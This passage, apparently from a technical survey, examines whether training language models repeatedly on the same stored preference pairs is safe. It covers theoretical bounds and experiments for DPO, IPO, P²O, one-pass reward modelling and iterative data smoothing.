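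The same division appears in linear regression, where a model with $d$ parameters learns from $N$ examples whose noise has variance $\sigma^2$. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) proves that with enough passes and a suitable step-size schedule, the error falls to about $\sigma^2 d/(2N)$. After one pass, the error is at least a constant times $\kappa\,\sigma^2 d/N$. The condition number $\kappa$, which can be very large, measures how much the loss's curvature varies across directions. Repetition removes the factor $\kappa$, but the remaining error still depends on $N$, the number of distinct examples.

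Repeated passes can also find patterns that a single pass misses, so limiting training to one pass to keep the guarantee can mean the model learns less. *High-dimensional learning dynamics of multi-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in multi-index models* (2026) studies targets that depend on only a few hidden directions in the input. For some of these targets, when the number of examples is proportional to the input's dimension, training for one pass reveals nothing about a hidden direction that repeated passes do find.

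### One stored label

With a single stored label in favour of A, each update changes the margin $u$ by $\eta\,(1 - \sigma(u))$ on average. This is positive at every margin, so reusing the label indefinitely drives the margin to infinity, though growth slows as the margin rises. With a step size of 0.01, the margin takes about 220 updates to reach 0.847, 2,200 to reach 3, and 15,000 to reach 5.

The population loss returns to its starting value after about 700 updates, when the margin reaches 1.8. At a margin of 5, the loss is 1.51, more than twice the starting value. Meanwhile, the policy's average regret on the stored label keeps shrinking towards zero.

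The KL penalty does not prevent this, although it was supposed to. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference policy that gives A and B equal probability, a margin of 3 leaves B with a probability of about one in ten trillion. Azar and colleagues show that if every stored label favours A, the policy that minimises the empirical DPO loss gives B zero probability however large $\beta$ is, even if A is truly preferred only 80% of the time.

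They demonstrated this with three responses and three stored preferences: A over B, B over C, and A over C. Training ran for 18,000 updates, each on nine preferences drawn at random with replacement, so each preference contributed to about 17,500 updates. DPO converged on always producing A at every strength of regularisation they tried, while IPO stayed closer to the reference policy when the regularisation was strong.

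IPO's finite target also depends on which labels were stored. When a policy can freely set one margin, the two methods settle as follows. IPO's log-ratio gap is multiplied by $\beta$ to put it on the same scale.

| Labels | DPO margin | IPO margin |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh at every update, 70% for A | 0.847 | 0.2 |
| Ten stored, 8 to 2 | 1.386 | 0.3 |
| One stored, for A | Infinite | 0.5 |

Azar and colleagues suggest that the older two-stage method partly avoids the problem by accident. Its reward model would also need an infinite reward gap to fit a unanimous label, but in practice developers regularise the model, which keeps the gap finite.

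In a real preference dataset, most pairs of responses appear once, with one label. If training could set every margin separately, DPO would push all of them towards infinity. A network can't do that as easily, because it shares parameters across pairs and the labels on similar pairs can counteract one another.

*Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane, 2026) proves that without label noise, the log-odds between the preferred and rejected responses grow without limit under DPO. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels is flipped, the log-odds settle at $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and a neutral reference policy, this again gives the margin of 0.847. The theorem averages over the noise, so it describes fresh labels or a very large dataset better than a small dataset used many times.

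In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the final log-odds were 1,041 with clean labels, and 114, 97 and 64 with 5%, 10% and 20% of the labels flipped. With $\beta = 0.1$, the formula gives 29, 22 and 14 for the noisy runs. It follows the fall in log-odds as noise increases, but the measured values are four to five times larger, and Xu and colleagues need a fitted constant to match them.

### Rapid overfitting after the first pass

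In the ten-label example, extra passes did no harm for a long time, but on other problems a single extra pass ruins the result. *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni, 2025) studies such problems under the assumptions of the one-pass guarantee, which are that the loss is convex with bounded gradients and the parameters are confined to a ball. The loss may have kinks, and the model has about 512 parameters for every training example.

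They set the step size in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, the choice that gives the best possible guarantee after one pass. At the end of the first pass, the excess population loss is at most of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. At the end of the second, it can exceed a constant that does not shrink however large $n$ is. More generally, for a step size $\eta$ and $T$ updates in total, the worst-case excess from the end of the second pass onwards is of order

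$$\frac{1}{\eta T} + \eta\sqrt{T}$$

With $\eta = 1/\sqrt{n}$ and $T = 2n$, the second term is $\sqrt{2}$, whatever the value of $n$.

The proof constructs a loss that leads training toward parameters that fit the stored data but do poorly on new examples. Each of the $n$ training examples is a random subset of a collection of more than $2^n$ directions, and each direction has a 50% chance of being in it. Parameters that point along one of an example's directions incur a high loss on that example. With so many directions, there is a good chance that at least one appears in none of the training examples. Moving along that direction does not raise the loss on the stored data, but it raises the loss on half of all new examples.

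During the first pass, the parameters barely move, but their small changes record which examples training has used. By the start of the second pass, the parameters encode the whole dataset, which is enough to identify a bad direction. A second part of the loss then steers the updates in that direction. This can't happen during the first pass, because any direction chosen then would have a 50% chance of appearing in each remaining example.

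Drawing examples at random with replacement only delays the problem. Some examples come up several times before others come up once, so it takes on the order of $n \log n$ draws to use all $n$. For 10,000 examples, that is about 92,000 updates, as many as in about nine passes, and the same bound applies from around that point.

A smaller step size reduces the problem. Balancing the two terms gives $\eta = T^{-3/4}$ and an excess loss of order $T^{-1/4}$. For 10,000 examples and ignoring constants, the excess loss is about 0.08 after two passes, compared with 0.01 after one pass with a step size tuned for one pass. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) obtains bounds for any number of passes on convex losses by reducing the step size as the number of updates grows.

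The theorem describes how the error scales, and its constants are small. In the part of the proof that covers 34 or more passes, the guaranteed excess is only about 1/24,000. Vansover-Hager and colleagues also leave open how quickly overfitting develops during the second pass, since their bounds apply only from the end of that pass.

### Which conditions a language model meets

A language model easily meets the condition on size. With 10,000 preference pairs, the construction needs about 5 million parameters, and even small language models have far more than that. It does not meet most of the others:

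- **Convexity.** The DPO loss is convex in the margin, but the margin is a complicated function of the network's parameters, so the loss is not convex in those.
- **Kinks.** The proof relies on a loss with kinks. DPO's logistic loss is smooth, and so are the activation functions in most current language models. Vansover-Hager and colleagues list the smooth case as an open question.
- **A bounded region and a fixed step size.** Developers don't normally confine the parameters to a ball, and they usually train with Adam, which adapts the size of each parameter's updates, on a schedule that lowers the step size over time.
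- **Worst-case data.** The construction chooses the loss and the data together to defeat the algorithm, and nobody designs preference data that way.

The result rules out a general proof, using only convexity and bounded gradients, that a step size tuned for one pass remains safe for two. It doesn't imply that a language model will collapse on its second pass. Experiments are needed to measure how much language models overfit in practice.

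The one-pass bound of $DG/\sqrt{n}$ also requires convexity, so it doesn't apply to a large network trained with a single pass over preference data. But the first step of the conversion requires only independence, so it holds for any network. During the first pass, the loss on each batch, measured before the update, is an unbiased estimate of the current policy's population loss. From the second pass onwards, the batch loss will usually underestimate the population loss, and the developer needs pairs kept out of training to estimate it.

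## Which guarantees survive repeated use of the same preferences?

A guarantee survives reuse if its proof never depends on a pair being new to the policy. Some proofs apply to the parameters that best fit the stored pairs, regardless of how many passes it takes to find them. Others limit how much any single pair can change the result, which keeps the population loss close to the empirical loss. Both kinds work best for convex problems, so they suit a reward model's final layer better than a whole language model.

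Researchers have also tried changing the training itself. IPO limits the harm from reuse by giving each margin a finite target. Proximal Preference Optimization (P²O, 2026) is meant to restrict how far the policy moves on each batch, but its proofs do not establish that reuse is safe. One method for training reward models needs only one pass over the data.

### The weights that fit best

With enough passes and a suitable step size, training approaches the minimum of the empirical loss. If that minimum is close to the truth, the number of passes it took to get there doesn't matter. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, bound the distance for a linear reward model:

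$$r_\theta(x,y) = \theta^\top \phi(x,y)$$

The function $\phi$ turns a prompt and a response into $d$ numbers, called features. It is usually a pretrained language model without its final layer, and training adjusts only the $d$ weights in $\theta$. The analysis assumes that judges follow the Bradley-Terry model with some true weights $\theta^*$. Minimising the logistic loss gives the maximum-likelihood estimate $\hat\theta$, the weights that make the stored labels most probable. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

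$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|_{\Sigma} \le C\,\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

- $n$ is the number of stored pairs.
- $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. Even at 1%, $\log(1/\delta)$ is only 4.6, which is negligible beside thousands of weights.
- $C$ is a constant that depends on how large the features and weights can be.
- $\Sigma$ is the average of $zz^\top$ over the stored pairs, where $z$ is the difference between the two responses' features.
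- $\|v\|_\Sigma$ means $\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma v}$.

Because $\theta^\top z$ is the reward gap between two responses, the left-hand side is the root-mean-square error in the reward gaps of the stored pairs.

The bound holds because the labels' errors largely cancel. At the true weights $\theta^*$, each label pulls the weights one way or the other, and the average pull is zero. Over many pairs, the empirical loss is therefore almost flat at $\theta^*$. It also curves upwards in every direction in which the stored pairs differ, so its minimum is close to $\theta^*$. In the earlier example with a 70% preference and a single margin, the estimate is typically off by about 0.69 with ten labels and 0.069 with 1,000, however many passes training makes over them.

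The bound also covers the kind of reuse that caused trouble for InstructGPT, where one ranking produced many overlapping pairs. Zhu and colleagues prove that splitting each ranking into pairs still gives an error of the same order, but $n$ is then the number of rankings, so the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine responses count as one observation. An estimator that treats each ranking as a whole is more accurate when there is a lot of data.

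The guarantee is weak when there are many weights. Llama-3-8B provides 4,096 features, so with 10,000 pairs the square root is 0.64 before multiplying by $C$. The guarantee also requires a limit on the size of the weights. With fewer pairs than features, some setting of the weights can usually match every label, and the loss then keeps falling as those weights grow. The estimate exists only because Zhu and colleagues confine $\theta$ to a ball, whose radius partly determines the result.

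Even accurate reward gaps on the stored pairs don't guarantee a good policy, since the policy may assign high probability to responses that those pairs represent poorly. The bound also doesn't apply to DPO on a full network, because the margin is not linear in the network's parameters.

### Sensitivity to one pair

Before 2015, the standard guarantees for stochastic gradient descent applied only when training used each example once. *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) removed this restriction by analyzing how much the trained model would change if one training example were different.

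Suppose two datasets of $n$ pairs differ in a single pair. We train one model on each, from the same starting point and in the same order, with step size $\eta$ and gradient norms of at most $G$.

1. The two runs are identical until the differing pair comes up.
2. An update on that pair can move the two runs in opposite directions, which separates their parameters by at most $2\eta G$.
3. On every other pair, both runs use the same loss. If it is convex and smooth and the step size is not too large, the update can't push the runs further apart.
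4. After $m$ passes, the differing pair has come up $m$ times, so the parameters are at most $2\eta G m$ apart. The loss on any pair then differs by at most $G$ times that distance.

If changing one pair hardly affects the loss on any pair, the model can't be doing much better on its stored pairs than on new ones. Hardt and colleagues prove that the expected gap between the population loss and the empirical loss is no larger than this sensitivity:

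$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\text{population loss} - \text{empirical loss}]\,\big| \le 2G^2\eta m$$

The bound grows in proportion to the number of passes, $m$. The number of pairs cancels out, so more data lowers the bound only if the developer also reduces the step size. With the step size from the one-pass guarantee, $D/(G\sqrt{n})$, the bound becomes $2GDm/\sqrt{n}$. For 10,000 pairs and $G = D = 1$, the bound is 0.02 after one pass, 0.06 after three and 0.2 after ten.

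These figures look very different from Vansover-Hager and colleagues' result, in which a second pass can ruin the model. The third step of the argument depends on a smooth loss, and theirs has kinks. Two almost identical models on either side of a kink can have very different gradients, so even an update on a shared pair can move them apart.

The bound can be very loose. For the ten stored labels in the earlier example, with a step size of 0.01, it allows a gap of 1.0 after 50 passes, while the actual gap was 0.087.

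A small gap is also not the same as a good policy, because an untrained policy has no gap at all. To bound the population loss, we need to add the optimisation error that remains on the stored pairs. For averaged parameters, the regret argument from the one-pass proof bounds that error by $D^2/(2\eta mn) + \eta G^2/2$. The total is

$$\frac{D^2}{2\eta m n} + \frac{\eta G^2}{2} + 2G^2\eta m$$

Setting $\eta = D/(2Gm\sqrt{n})$ makes the first and last terms each equal to $GD/\sqrt{n}$ and the middle term smaller. A developer who makes three passes would therefore use a third of the single-pass step size. The total stays at roughly $2GD/\sqrt{n}$ for any number of passes, so reuse is safe under these assumptions but brings no provable gain.

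Regularisation can remove the dependence on the number of passes. *Algorithmic stability and hypothesis complexity* (2017) notes that adding a penalty on the squared size of the parameters makes any convex loss strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least some amount $\gamma$ in every direction. Each update on a shared pair then brings the two runs closer together. Their separation levels off when this effect balances that of the differing pair, and the gap stays below about $2G^2/(\gamma n)$ however long training lasts. With 10,000 pairs, $G = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, this bound is 0.02. However, training now minimises the loss plus a penalty, and the best parameters for that sum may not be the best ones for the original loss.

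For neural networks, whose losses are not convex, Hardt and colleagues obtain a weaker result. If step sizes shrink during training, the number of updates can grow slightly faster than the number of examples, as $n^c$ for some $c$ just above 1. The differing example probably won't come up until training is well under way, when the steps are small. If $c$ were 1.1, 10,000 pairs would allow about 25,000 single-pair updates, or two and a half passes.

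Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, also limit the total amount of training, but for preference losses specifically. Their guarantee covers DPO, IPO and SLiC as long as the step size multiplied by the number of updates stays below a limit proportional to $1/\beta^2$. Training can reuse the same preferences within that limit. Im and Li assume that the prompts' internal representations cluster around two directions, one for each preferred answer, and that random errors flip a fraction of the labels. If the clusters are tight and far enough apart, and the error rate is sufficiently below 50%, the trained model ranks almost all new pairs correctly.

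They tested this by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B for two passes on statements about an AI's preferences, with up to half of the labels flipped. Accuracy was more robust to label noise on statements about acausal trade than on statements about removing safety precautions, whose two clusters were closer together. This supports the role of separation in the theory. The experiments varied the noise but not the number of passes, so they don't measure how much reuse a real model can tolerate.

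### When repetition improves the guarantee

In least-squares regression, which minimises the average squared error, reusing data can be necessary for the best guarantee. Pillaud-Vivien, Rudi and Bach (2018), in *Statistical Optimality of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Hard Learning Problems*, show that one pass over the data is optimal on easy, low-dimensional problems, but that only multiple passes achieve the best possible rate on harder ones.

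Gradient descent learns slowly in directions along which the features vary little. If the correct answer depends on many such directions, training runs out of new examples before the model has learned them. The best number of passes increases with the size of the dataset, because a larger dataset determines the answer more precisely and so makes it worth optimising for longer.

These results concern squared losses, so they don't apply to DPO's logistic loss. They are more relevant to IPO. In a log-linear policy, the log-probability of a response is a weighted sum of fixed features, apart from a normalising term that cancels between two responses to the same prompt. IPO's loss is then an ordinary least-squares problem with the same target value for every pair. A real language model also learns its features, so its IPO loss doesn't reduce to ordinary least squares.

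### A finite target for the margin

IPO asks for the same log-ratio gap, $1/(2\beta)$, on every stored pair. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of the labels on one pair favours A, and let $h$ be A's log-ratio minus B's. A label for B reverses the sign of the target, so the average loss is

$$p\Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 + (1-p)\Big(h + \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

and its minimum is at

$$h = \frac{2p-1}{2\beta}$$

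With $\beta = 0.1$, a single label for A gives a gap of 5, and an 8-to-2 split gives a gap of 3. The correct gap for a true preference of 70% is 2. In the table, the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, and the last column averages IPO's loss over all judges.

| Labels | Log-ratio gap | Probability of A | Population loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (start of training) | 0 | 50% | 25 |
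| Fresh at every update, 70% for A | 2 | 88% | 21 |
| Ten stored, 8 to 2 | 3 | 95% | 22 |
| One stored, for A | 5 | 99.3% | 30 |

With IPO, unlimited reuse of the single label makes the policy worse than it was at the start, but the loss stops rising at 30, whereas DPO's loss has no limit. With the ten stored labels, DPO ends with odds of about a million to one in favour of A, while IPO ends with odds of 20 to one. Neither method corrects the sampling error in the labels.

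Azar and colleagues also prove that if the policy can set each response's probability separately and the sampling policy can produce every response that the reference policy can, IPO's population loss has only one minimum, so training can't settle on a worse solution.

IPO's protection matters most for responses that have few labels. If a response never wins a comparison, DPO drives its probability to zero. Azar and colleagues expect such responses to be common in language modelling, since most possible responses appear once or not at all. Their tests of IPO involved only three or four possible responses, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't measure how much IPO helps language models.

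The drawback is that the target doesn't depend on how much evidence there is. A thousand unanimous labels produce the same gap of 5 as one label. If the policy already has a gap of 8 on a pair that all judges agree on, IPO pushes it back down to 5. Decreasing $\beta$ would raise the target, but it would do so for every pair, including those with a single unreliable label.

### Clipped updates in P²O

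PPO already makes several updates on each batch of responses, and it relies on clipping to stop the policy from moving too far. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal Preference Optimization*, add a similar mechanism to DPO so that it can reuse stored pairs. Their method, P²O, works as follows:

1. Take a batch of stored pairs and save a copy of the current policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$.
2. For each response, compute the ratio $\rho = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)$, which is 1 at first and changes as the policy moves.
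3. Multiply each response's term in the DPO margin by its ratio, which gives $\rho_w \beta h_{\pi_\theta}(y_w) - \rho_l \beta h_{\pi_\theta}(y_l)$.
4. Compute the same margin with both ratios clipped to the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$, and put the smaller of the two margins into the logistic loss.
5. Make $K$ updates on the batch, then save a new copy and move on to the next batch.

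The loss also penalizes KL divergence from the reference policy. The recommended settings are $\varepsilon = 0.15$ and $K = 3$. The clipping range is narrow for long responses, because a 15% increase in the probability of a 200-token response requires each token's probability to rise by only about 0.07% on average.

For $T$ batches, a smooth loss $\mathcal{L}$ with lowest value $\mathcal{L}^*$, and gradients no longer than $G$, the convergence bound is

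$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_i)\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2\,(\mathcal{L}(\theta_0)-\mathcal{L}^*)}{\eta T K} + K\varepsilon^2G^2$$

More repeats shrink the first term, because training makes more progress on each batch, but increase the second term, which accounts for the error that clipping introduces.

To choose $K$, Liu, Jiang and colleagues use a similar trade-off for the variance of the gradient:

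$$\text{Var}_K \approx \frac{\text{Var}_1}{K} + K\varepsilon^2\sigma_A^2$$

The best $K$ is $\sqrt{\text{Var}_1}/(\varepsilon\sigma_A)$, where $\text{Var}_1$ is the variance with one update per batch and $\sigma_A^2$ is the variance of the squared preference margin. If the two variances are equal, this is $1/\varepsilon = 1/0.15$, or about 6.7.

### Problems with P²O's guarantee

The convergence bound concerns the gradient of the training loss, so it doesn't rule out overfitting. DPO's gradient on a single stored label also approaches zero as the margin goes to infinity, and a guarantee for reuse should rule out that kind of overfitting. The paper also shows that, at certain stationary points, the policy ranks every training pair as its label does, which means it reproduces any labeling mistakes. Im and Li cite estimates that more than 25% of the labels are noisy in HH-RLHF, an Anthropic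 dialogue dataset and one of P²O's three benchmarks.

The variance formula has a more basic problem. Its first term assumes that $K$ gradients from the same batch are nearly independent, as if each repeat used new pairs. But the stored labels are the same every time. If the repeated gradients have a correlation of $c$, the variance of their average is

$$\text{Var}_1\,\frac{1 + (K-1)\,c}{K}$$

This equals $\text{Var}_1/K$ when $c = 0$, but stays at $\text{Var}_1$ for any number of repeats when $c = 1$. The proof justifies independence by assuming that $\varepsilon$ is small, but a small $\varepsilon$ is meant to keep the policy almost unchanged between repeats, which would make the gradients more alike. Using a mistaken label three times triples its weight without adding any new judgments.

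Clipping also doesn't stop updates in P²O the way it does in PPO. In PPO, the ratio multiplies a fixed score for each response, so once clipping fixes the ratio, the term is constant and its gradient is zero. In P²O, the ratio multiplies $\beta h_{\pi_\theta}(y)$, which still depends on the policy. When clipping holds the winner's ratio at 1.15, the gradient of its term is 1.15 times that of the same term in DPO. Liu, Jiang and colleagues write that clipped pairs contribute no gradient, but their gradient formula contradicts this.

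The bound on the KL divergence from the saved copy doesn't supply the missing guarantee, because it assumes the ratios stay within the clipping range. It also restricts only the stored responses, so the policy could still change its probabilities for all the others.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues tested different values of $K$ on GPT-2 with HH-RLHF. The middle column below shows the results of their variance formula with both variances set to 1.

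| Updates per batch | Variance from the formula | Accuracy on test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.31 | Collapsed |

With five updates, accuracy collapsed and the KL divergence rose above 60, although by the formula five should have been better than three. Liu, Jiang and colleagues attribute this to ratios drifting outside the clipping range after too many updates. We should expect this drift if clipped responses still have a gradient.

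The improvement from 0.51 to 0.56 may be due to chance. Each experiment used 400 training pairs and 100 test pairs, so an accuracy near 0.5 has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. P²O's accuracy with GPT-2 on HH-RLHF also varies across experiments: it is 0.62 in the main results, 0.56 in the test of $K$ and 0.547 in a comparison of stability.

The comparison with DPO was also uneven. All methods made two passes over the data, but the settings list three updates per batch only for P²O and its variant PKTO. Each pair therefore contributed to six updates in P²O and apparently two in DPO. The results don't show how DPO would have performed with six.

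In one experiment, removing the clipping from P²O raised the KL divergence to about 61. This shows that P²O needs clipping. It doesn't show that DPO does, because P²O multiplies each term by a ratio that can grow exponentially without clipping, and DPO has no such ratio. In the stability comparison, DPO ended with a KL divergence of 1.125 per token, compared with 0.871 for P²O.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues write that P²O and PKTO took the top two places in all nine combinations of model and dataset. Their table of results does not support this:

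| Model and dataset | DPO | P²O | PKTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Orca | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| GPT-2-medium, Orca | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.2 (1B), Orca | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.2 (1B), HH-RLHF | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.65 |

On the two larger models, DPO clearly beat P²O on Orca, a dataset focused on reasoning. On UltraFeedback, a set of instructions with preference labels from GPT-4, 11 of the 15 accuracies across all methods and models were below 0.5, the score expected from guessing. The largest model had 1 billion parameters. Limiting how far the policy moves may well make reuse safer, but these proofs and experiments are not strong evidence for it.

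### Learning a reward model in one pass

Reuse may be unnecessary if a single pass can extract nearly as much from each pair as repeated passes would. *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) shows how to do this for a linear reward model like the one Zhu and colleagues studied.

The method is a form of online mirror descent, in which each update balances the loss on the newest example against the distance from the current parameters. The choice of distance is what makes one pass enough. Let $z_t$ be the difference in features for pair $t$, and let $c_t$ be 1 if the judge chose the first response and 0 otherwise. The update is

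$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,A_t^{-1}\big(\sigma(z_t^\top\theta_t) - c_t\big)\,z_t$$

followed by a projection that keeps the weights within a fixed region. The matrix $A_t$ adds up $\sigma'(z^\top\theta)\,zz^\top$ over the pairs so far, plus a small constant, where $\sigma'$ is the slope of the logistic function. It records how much information past pairs have provided in each direction. Training takes large steps in directions that few pairs have tested and small steps in those that many pairs have.

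With a single margin near 0.847, $A_t$ grows by about 0.21 per label, so the effective step size after $t$ labels is about $\eta/(0.21t)$. If $\eta = 1$, a new label moves the margin almost exactly as much as it would change the maximum-likelihood estimate computed from all the labels so far, so the method gets close to that estimate without revisiting old labels.

An earlier version of the paper, *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline* (2025), compares how the two methods scale. The table shows this for $T$ pairs and $d$ weights, ignoring constants and, in the first row, logarithmic factors.

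| | Maximum likelihood | One pass |
|---|---|---|
| Bound on the typical error in reward gaps | $\kappa\sqrt{d/T}$ | $\sqrt{\kappa d/T}$ |
| Time for a fixed dataset | $T\log T$ | $T$ |
| Time if every new pair triggers an update | $T^2\log T$ | $T$ |
| Past pairs kept in storage | All | None |

Reuse adds the factor $\log T$ because maximum likelihood needs about that many passes to get close enough to its minimum. The practical difference is smaller than the third row suggests, since a developer could collect many new pairs before refitting the model. The one-pass method also has to store $A_t$, which has about 16.8 million entries for 4,096 features, regardless of the number of pairs.

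The constant $\kappa$ is the reciprocal of the logistic function's smallest slope over the allowed reward gaps. It is about 22 if gaps can reach 3, and about 22,000 if they can reach 10. The one-pass method's error bound is smaller than maximum likelihood's by a factor of $\sqrt{\kappa}$, but both are upper bounds, and maximum likelihood's actual error may be below its bound.

This guarantee allows the pairs to depend on the model, so the model can be used to choose which responses to compare next, but it requires each label to be new. A second pass over the same pairs would count their information twice in $A_t$, although each pair still had only one label. The calculated error would shrink without any new evidence.

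Li and colleagues tested the one-pass method on reward models built from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using UltraFeedback. With 30,000 randomly chosen pairs, it reached a lower loss faster than maximum likelihood and was more accurate on held-out pairs. A second experiment allowed only 6,400 pairs, chosen either at random or by an active method that favours informative comparisons.

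| Method | Choice of pairs | Llama accuracy | Llama time | Qwen accuracy | Qwen time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | Random | 69.5% | 4,876 s | 67.4% | 4,653 s |
| Maximum likelihood | Active | 69.8% | 4,982 s | 67.3% | 4,701 s |
| One pass | Random | 69.0% | 1,456 s | 66.8% | 1,312 s |
| One pass | Active | 70.4% | 1,489 s | 67.1% | 1,325 s |

The rows with random pairs isolate the effect of the training method. The one-pass method was about half a percentage point less accurate on both models, which is within the reported variation of about half a point, and it took roughly 30% as long. Its best result, 70.4% on Llama, also depended on active selection, which made much less difference on Qwen.

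The theorem doesn't strictly cover these runs, because Li and colleagues approximated the inverse of $A_t$, which is too slow to compute exactly at this scale. The theory also assumes fixed features and a linear reward, so it doesn't apply directly to DPO on a full language model.

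## What happens in practice when the same preferences are repeated?

Reward models often start to overfit after one or two passes over the same preferences. Results for DPO are mixed. In two experiments, a second and third pass changed little, but in another, the validation loss rose after the first pass. Generated responses can also get worse during the first pass, even while the loss on held-out pairs is still falling.

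### Overlapping pairs in InstructGPT

OpenAI's 6-billion-parameter reward model for InstructGPT tended to overfit after a single pass over the data, so OpenAI trained it for only one. When the pairs were shuffled, the model overfit even within one pass. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* explains that when a labeller ranks nine responses, each response appears in eight pairs, so it could contribute to eight separate updates in one pass even though each pair was used only once.

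Keeping each prompt's pairs in one batch solved this and also saved computation, because the model processed each response once instead of once per pair.

The new batches also changed how much weight each prompt had in training. Lambert notes that developers average the loss over a prompt's pairs, which gives every prompt the same weight. In a shuffled dataset, a ranking of nine responses has six times the weight of a ranking of four, because it produces 36 pairs rather than 6. OpenAI's fix changed both the reuse and the weights, so the large improvement in validation accuracy doesn't show how much harm the reuse alone had done.

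### Iterative data smoothing

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, trace overfitting in reward models to responses that appear in very few comparisons. In their example, response A has a true reward of 1, while B and C have rewards of 0. The dataset compares A with B 1,000 times and A with C once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, C wins that comparison 27% of the time. If it does, a reward model that fits the stored labels perfectly gives C an infinitely higher reward than A, and a policy that maximises this reward will choose C.

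The example also shows why a short training run can work better than a long one. Starting from equal rewards, one gradient step over the whole dataset changes each response's reward in proportion to its wins minus its losses. A wins about 731 of its 1,000 comparisons with B and loses its only comparison with C, so its net score is about 461, while C's is 1. With further training, the gap between A and B settles near its true value, but the single label favoring C over A keeps raising C's reward until it exceeds A's.

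The remedy that Zhu and colleagues propose is to change the labels along with the model. Each pass has three steps:

1. Update the reward model on the stored pairs, using their current labels.
2. For each pair, compute the probability that the updated model gives to the first response winning.
3. Move the label part of the way towards that probability.

If $c$ is the label, which starts at 1 or 0, the last step is

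$$c \leftarrow (1-\lambda)\,c + \lambda\,\sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\lambda$ sets how quickly the labels change. When a comparison is rare, the model's prediction moves slowly, and the label drifts towards that prediction before it can push the reward very far. When a comparison is common, the model learns the true preference long before the labels have changed much.

The earlier example with a single margin and a true preference of 70% shows the effect. The table gives the margin after unlimited passes, using a step size of 0.01 for the margin and $\lambda = 0.001$, the values in Zhu and colleagues' simulations.

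| Stored labels | Ordinary training | With smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| One, for A | Infinite | 1.63 |
| Ten, 8 to 2 | 1.386 | 1.31 |
| 1,000, 700 to 300 | 0.847 | 0.847 |

At a margin of 1.63, the population loss is 0.668, slightly lower than the 0.693 at the start of training. Smoothing therefore makes it safe to reuse the single label indefinitely in this example, although it doesn't recover the correct margin.

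Zhu and colleagues also tested the method on reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. They relabelled the comparisons in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which served as the ground truth. With ordinary training, the models began to overfit after one or two passes, as measured by loss on test pairs, but with smoothing the test loss kept falling until training converged. The researchers then used PPO to train a 125-million-parameter policy against each reward model. The policy's true reward began to fall within a few thousand steps with the ordinary reward models but kept rising with the smoothed ones.

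The theory doesn't cover these runs, because it guarantees accurate rewards for common comparisons only if the labels barely change over the whole run. The experiments used $\lambda = 0.7$, which replaces most of each label after one pass. Zhu and colleagues also found it helpful to return to the best checkpoint at the end of each pass, which may explain part of the steady fall in test loss. The simulated labels followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, unlike human labels.

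### Several passes of DPO

Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024), in *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, used DPO to train a model to avoid any topic its instructions ruled out. For example, a chatbot for applicants to British universities might be instructed not to discuss American ones. A language model generated roughly 162,000 conversations in which the chatbot's last reply mentioned the forbidden topic, then rewrote that reply to avoid it. In each pair, the rewritten reply was preferred to the original. With 96% of the conversations in the training set and batches of 64, one pass took about 2,400 updates.

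OpenHermes-7B, a model based on Llama 2, avoided the topic in 65.6% of validation conversations before DPO. The rate rose to 80.2% after one pass through the preference data, 81.2% after two and 82.8% after three. The first pass produced 85% of the total improvement. The validation set held only about 3,000 conversations, so the one-point gain from the second pass could be due to chance.

Castricato and colleagues used one pass for their final models to preserve the models' other abilities. The 7-billion-parameter model's average score on four general benchmarks rose slightly, from 57.4 to 58.1. Because this model was trained for only one pass, its score doesn't show whether a second or third pass would have lowered the average.

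In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) varied the number of passes together with the learning rate and $\beta$. They trained Gemma-7B with DPO on UltraFeedback and measured how often the margin was positive on validation pairs, meaning that the policy's implied reward favoured the response GPT-4 had preferred.

| Learning rate | $\beta$ | One pass | Two passes | Three passes |
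|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.03 | 78.1% | 80.5% | 79.7% |
| $1 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.1 | 79.1% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.03 | 80.0% | 80.2% | 79.1% |
| $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.1 | 80.0% | 79.9% | 78.7% |

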